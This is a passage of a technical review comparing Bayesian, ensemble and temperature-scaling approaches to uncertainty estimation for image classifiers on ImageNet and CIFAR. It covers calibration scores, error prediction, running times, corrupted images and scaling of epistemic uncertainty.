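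Eighteen of the nineteen methods have ImageNet results. The exception is DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which had memory and stability problems at that size. DUQ learns one centre per class in the network's feature space and reports high uncertainty for an image far from every centre. The memory problem probably has two causes. DUQ's training penalty depends on how sensitive the similarity to the centres is to the input image, so training has to differentiate twice. DUQ also has a separate weight matrix for each class. If each matrix were 2,048 by 2,048, the width of ResNet-50's features, a thousand of them would take 17 GB, more than the 11 GB on the cards used (our arithmetic). With CIFAR-10's ten classes they would take 0.17 GB.

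One task was to predict from a model's uncertainty which of its answers were wrong, scored by AUROC. Most methods scored within 0.014 of the plain network, and recent methods such as HET-XL did no better than deep ensembles or dropout. The two exceptions were evidential methods, which train the network to output a distribution over probabilities in a single forward pass. They predicted errors considerably better but classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared once Mucsányi and colleagues required the methods to have similar accuracy.

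A related task measures accuracy when the classifier abstains on its most uncertain images, averaged over all abstention rates. Most methods scored within 0.03 of one another, and only a few beat the plain network.

The methods differed more on calibration. Last-layer Laplace and temperature scaling had only matched the plain network at predicting errors, but they reduced ECE sharply. Both use held-out images to fit the uncertainty estimate. Temperature scaling fits T, and the Laplace version fits the width of the prior. Since last-layer Laplace with Kronecker factors acts much like a temperature that varies from image to image, the two may be making nearly the same correction. The benchmark is therefore clearer evidence for fitting a parameter on held-out data than for using a posterior over weights.

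Bayesian methods are also meant to give a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which temperature scaling cannot. They usually do this by splitting entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts. For all twelve methods on ImageNet that allow such a split, the two parts ranked images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training set. Mucsányi and colleagues, using a different formula for the split, estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Computing both parts therefore gives little more information than computing one.

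The rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 predicted their rankings on ImageNet poorly, with a correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of the thirteen tasks. Much of the evidence for Laplace variants, Markov chain methods and Bayesian ensembles comes from CIFAR, so their ranking there may not hold on ImageNet.

### Measured prediction times

Mucsányi and colleagues also published running times for both datasets. The ratios to the plain network are our arithmetic.

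| | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Ratio | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.061 s | 1.0 | 0.063 s | 1.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 s | 1.3 | 0.061 s | 1.0 |
| SNGP | 0.092 s | 1.5 | 0.070 s | 1.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.393 s | 6.4 | 0.067 s | 1.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.482 s | 7.9 | 0.343 s | 5.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.12 s | 35 | 2.03 s | 32 |
| DDU | 2.39 s | 39 | 0.204 s | 3.2 |
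| SWAG | 2.87 s | 47 | 3.22 s | 51 |

The text describes both sets of numbers as times per epoch, but the ImageNet caption describes times per batch. An ImageNet epoch in 0.061 seconds would mean processing 21 million images per second, so the ImageNet figures must be per batch, and the CIFAR-10 figures probably are too. The text also swaps the two datasets. The captions have them right, because DUQ appears in only one of the tables, which must be the one for CIFAR-10.

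Small differences in measured running time are not meaningful. Temperature scaling appeared to slow a ResNet-50 by a quarter, which its 1,000 divisions cannot do, and Mucsányi and colleagues warn that the state of the computing cluster affected the timings of methods with similar speeds. The large ratios are more reliable. SWAG and dropout took 35 to 47 times as long as the plain network on ImageNet and did not stand out on calibration.

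Last-layer Laplace took about as long as the plain network on CIFAR-10 but 6.4 times as long on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues used the linearised formula for CIFAR-10 but drew samples for ImageNet, because the formula would have needed about 450 GB of GPU memory there. The high memory use probably comes from the software. If a program stores the last layer's Jacobian with all its zeros, each image takes 8.2 GB, and 55 images take 450 GB (our arithmetic). With Kronecker factors, the formula needs only the 2,049 features of each image and two small matrices.

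DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) runs the network once and then measures how typical the image's features are of each class. Its ratio rose from 3.2 to 39 because it keeps a separate covariance for every class. For ImageNet's thousand classes, these take 17 GB, and comparing one image with all of them takes 4.2 billion multiplications, about as many as running the ResNet-50 itself (our arithmetic).

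### Comparing methods at their best temperature

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that the usual scores give misleading rankings unless the temperature is first tuned for each method. NLL is sensitive to temperature, so two methods can swap places just because training happened to leave one closer to its best temperature.

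To fix this, they compute NLL at the best temperature, so that each method is scored with a correction any user could add. They split the test images randomly into two halves, fit the temperature T on each half and score the other half with it, then average the results over five repeats. After this correction, ordinary networks matched variational inference, Kronecker-factored Laplace and dropout in most cases on three CIFAR architectures.

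Temperature scaling can also reveal a gain. Test-time augmentation averages a network's predictions over randomly cropped and flipped versions of an image. Adding it to an ensemble of ResNet-50s on ImageNet made NLL worse before temperature scaling, but better when each ensemble used its best temperature.

Ashukha and colleagues object to two other common scores. One is ECE, whose estimates have a bias that differs from model to model.

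They also object to the AUROC for predicting errors, because each network makes different errors and is therefore scored on a different task. Suppose six images have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and a network is wrong on the third, fifth and sixth. Its AUROC is 0.89. A better network with the same confidences is wrong only on the third image, and its AUROC is 0.40 (our arithmetic). This weakens the evidence from the band of 0.014 in the larger benchmark, and may explain why the less accurate evidential methods did so well there. The accuracy after refusals has less of this flaw, and it led to the same conclusion.

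Even the corrected NLL largely tracks accuracy. Across the networks Ashukha and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two was above 0.95.

### How many ordinary networks a method is worth

An improvement of 0.02 in NLL is hard to interpret on its own. Ashukha and colleagues therefore convert NLL into a number of networks, which they call the deep ensemble equivalent. It is the size of the smallest deep ensemble whose corrected NLL is at least as good as the method's:

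DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which NLL_ensemble(l) ≤ NLL_method(k)

Here k is the number of weight samples the method averages, and both NLLs use the best temperature. Fractional scores come from linear interpolation between neighbouring ensemble sizes. For example, if one network has an NLL of 0.95 and an ensemble of two has 0.89, a method that reaches 0.91 scores 1.67. A method that is no better than one network scores 1, however many samples it uses.

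The scale requires training many ordinary networks. Ashukha and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 130 epochs each. One network took about 5.5 days on an Nvidia V100, so all 50 took about 275 GPU-days by our calculation.

The methods fell into three groups on this scale. Cyclical Markov chain sampling and snapshot ensembles, which save the weights at the end of each cycle of a rising and falling learning rate, came closest to deep ensembles. SWAG and a related method did worse, and dropout, Kronecker-factored Laplace and variational inference came last. Many methods averaged dozens of samples but did only as well as a few independent networks. A deep ensemble beat every other method at the same number of forward passes.

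The ranking of the methods depends on whether computation is more limited in training or at prediction time. On CIFAR, the snapshot methods matched the quality of a deep ensemble with two to five times fewer training epochs, but they could need up to 25 times as much computation at prediction time. On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles soon stopped improving with more samples, which Ashukha and colleagues attribute to poor settings of the learning-rate cycle. They took most settings from the original papers, so some methods may be better than their scores here. The test predates IVON and included no vision transformers.

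With test-time augmentation, which here means averaging predictions over random crops, a single ResNet-50 came close to a plain deep ensemble on ImageNet with the same number of forward passes. This method stores only one network and needs no extra training or posterior. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference improved when combined with test-time augmentation, but only to about the level of a single network with the same augmentation. Many Bayesian papers on ImageNet omit both this baseline and temperature scaling.

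### Ten splits of the ImageNet validation set

David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared a Bayesian method over the whole network directly with temperature scaling on ImageNet. The method finds the 30 weight directions in which the loss of a trained network curves most steeply, and samples weights along them:

θ = θ* + β · Σᵢ εᵢ nᵢ / √(κᵢ + λᵢ)

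Here nᵢ is one of the 30 directions, κᵢ is the curvature along it, λᵢ is the strength of the prior along it and εᵢ is a random number from a standard Gaussian. The factor β sets the overall width. For ResNet-50, the 30 directions take up 3.1 GB by our calculation. The full method also steps along a path through nearby weight settings and samples around each point on it, which is why it is called "tubular". On ImageNet the path made no difference, so the main test sampled only around the trained weights.

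The test used a standard ResNet-50 from PyTorch's collection. David split the 50,000 validation images into two random halves, used one half to choose the settings by NLL and to fit T for temperature scaling, and measured the results on the other. The table gives averages over ten such splits. We calculated the tubular method's accuracy and NLL by adding the reported differences to the plain network's values.

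| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.06% | 0.964 | 0.0377 |
| Temperature scaling, average T = 1.13 | 76.06% | 0.951 | 0.0213 |
| Tubular Laplace, 25 samples | 75.78% | 0.970 | 0.0254 |

The tubular method lowered ECE in all ten splits, by about a third on average, but accuracy fell and NLL rose in every split. Temperature scaling lowered ECE by more and also improved NLL. David recommends temperature scaling when calibration is the only aim. The ten splits show how much the choice of images affects the results, but all use one trained network, so the evidence does not cover other architectures.

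The computing time differs far more than the scores. The tubular method runs the network 25 times per image and, like SWAG, recomputes the batch-normalisation averages for every sample. Its search over 18 combinations of width and prior strength, with 25 samples each, takes 11 million runs of the network per split, compared with 25,000 for fitting T (our arithmetic).

Held-out images largely determine the width of this Gaussian. In the first split, the chosen prior strength was 628 for nearly all of the network, while the curvature in the 30 directions ranged from 96 to 349. The prior strength therefore exceeds the curvature in all 30 directions, and their widths differ by only about 16%. An ordinary Laplace approximation would multiply the curvature by the number of training images, 1.28 million. By our arithmetic, this would make the Gaussian roughly a thousand times narrower in a direction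 outside the last layer. David describes the result as a tempered Gaussian rather than a matched Laplace covariance. The curvature determines the directions, but β and the prior strength act much like a temperature.

Increasing the variance between sampled predictions did not help either. In one split, going from 30 to 100 directions raised this variance by about 80%, while NLL went from 0.971 to 0.972. Temperature scaling cannot provide this variance, but the ImageNet experiments did not test whether it could be used to detect unfamiliar images.

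Ashukha and colleagues would require a temperature to be applied to the averaged predictions of the tubular method, but David did not apply one. A temperature might close part of the gap in NLL, but it could not recover the lost 0.28 points of accuracy.

### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

A temperature fitted on ordinary images might fail when the images change. David tested this on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, using 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. The last column gives the AUROC for telling photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-100 images.

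| | NLL | ECE | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.040 | 0.096 | 2.776 | 0.234 | 0.849 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.960 | 0.028 | 2.390 | 0.118 | 0.870 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.953 | 0.048 | 2.554 | 0.172 | 0.780 |
| Tubular Laplace | 0.951 | 0.013 | 2.464 | 0.118 | 0.867 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.805 | 0.017 | 2.292 | 0.114 | 0.862 |
| Last-layer Laplace, linearised | 1.492 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported | 0.903 |

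On clean images the tubular method beat temperature scaling, the opposite of the ImageNet result. On corrupted images, temperature scaling fitted on clean images had a better NLL than the tubular method and the same ECE. Only the deep ensemble beat temperature scaling on both measures, and its advantage in ECE was tiny. Every method was badly calibrated on the corrupted images, with an ECE above 0.11.

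Last-layer Laplace was the best method at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.903, but the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.368. Its predictions were far too uncertain on all images, and even more so on the house numbers. David used the prior that maximises the Laplace estimate of the probability of the training data. A prior chosen for good NLL on held-out images would have made the Gaussian so narrow that the method would have been practically the same as the plain network. Choosing a Bayesian method by its calibration can therefore remove the benefit someone wanted from it, such as better detection of unfamiliar images.

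Corruption harmed uncertainty estimates less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. At the strongest corruption, ImageNet accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for predicting errors hardly changed for any method except the Mahalanobis detector, so this robustness gives no reason to prefer a posterior. On CIFAR-10, the scores fell with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest the wide variety of ImageNet's training images may explain the difference.

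The Mahalanobis detector fits a mean for each class and a shared covariance to the features at several layers, then trains a small classifier to tell ordinary images from corrupted ones. It has no posterior over weights. It was the best method at detecting ImageNet images corrupted at the severity it had trained on, but it lost its lead one level higher. DDU, which also measures how typical an image's features are, had the lowest AUROC, 0.675. Epistemic uncertainty from the entropy decomposition did not help much. Among the methods that output a distribution, the best was an ensemble of output layers on one shared network, but it did no better than the plain network when the epistemic part of its uncertainty was used as the detector.

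The stronger evidence for Bayesian and ensemble methods comes from a few of the earlier experiments. SWAG stayed better calibrated than temperature scaling when the test images came from another dataset, and ensembles did better at recognising unfamiliar images and at joint predictions. These gains are modest, and the SWAG result comes from small images.

### Epistemic uncertainty as the training set grows

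One argument against Bayesian methods on ImageNet is that 1.28 million images leave little for a posterior to be uncertain about. In simple statistical models, epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured whether deep networks follow the same rule. They trained networks on growing subsets of the data, computed the epistemic part of the entropy split on a fixed test set and fitted a power law:

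epistemic uncertainty ∝ N^γ

The researchers used dropout, deep ensembles, Markov chain sampling and other methods on ResNets and vision transformers. In most settings, uncertainty followed a steadily falling curve. They conclude that the data in deep learning are "typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible".

Halving the uncertainty takes twice as much data if the exponent γ is −1, four times as much if γ is −0.5, and about a thousand times as much if γ is −0.1 (our arithmetic). The exponents varied with the architecture, the optimiser and the uncertainty method in ways that Rosso and colleagues could not predict. In one case, where they combined dropout with a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data.

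Several of their experiments used four subsets, containing 25% to 100% of the training images. A power law is hard to tell from other smooth curves over a fourfold range, so extrapolating far beyond that range is risky. Their largest-scale test trained a small classifier on up to a million points in the plane, and the prediction from smaller sets held.

The dropout results need particular caution because dropout's relative noise does not shrink as the training set grows, so some disagreement between runs remains by construction. Deep ensembles and Markov chain samples do not have this flaw and showed the same steady decline, which makes the general finding more believable than the dropout results alone would.

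Rosso and colleagues used ImageNet only with its images shrunk to 32 pixels a side. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with dropout on nine subsets of it, and ran Markov chain sampling over only the first layer or two of a ResNet-18. They therefore did not measure how much epistemic uncertainty a ViT-B/16 has after training on full-size ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty was only slightly lower in larger vision transformers. Doubling the number of weights lowered it by at most 13% (our calculation from the reported slopes).

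Pretraining seems to matter more. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 and applied a Laplace approximation to the fine-tuned weights, its uncertainty stayed flat regardless of the size of the fine-tuning set. They attribute this to the vast amount of text the model had already learned from. A vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection than ImageNet may behave the same way. If so, a posterior built during fine-tuning would barely reflect how much ImageNet data the network has seen.

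Rosso and colleagues measured how large epistemic uncertainty is, while the benchmarks measured whether using it improves predictions, so the two sets of results are compatible. Networks sampled from a posterior can disagree visibly on ImageNet, and averaging their predictions can still calibrate no better than temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.13.

### Evidence from working systems

Mucsányi and colleagues write that the best methods for calibration and for predicting errors "are ready for deployment". They base this judgement on benchmark scores. Neither their study nor the comparisons by Ashukha and colleagues and by David report which method an organisation chose for a system in use, why, or what it gained. The benchmarks also don't match many real uses. For example, an operator who mainly wants to refuse doubtful images would care about accuracy at one fixed refusal rate, but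 the benchmark averages accuracy over all refusal rates.
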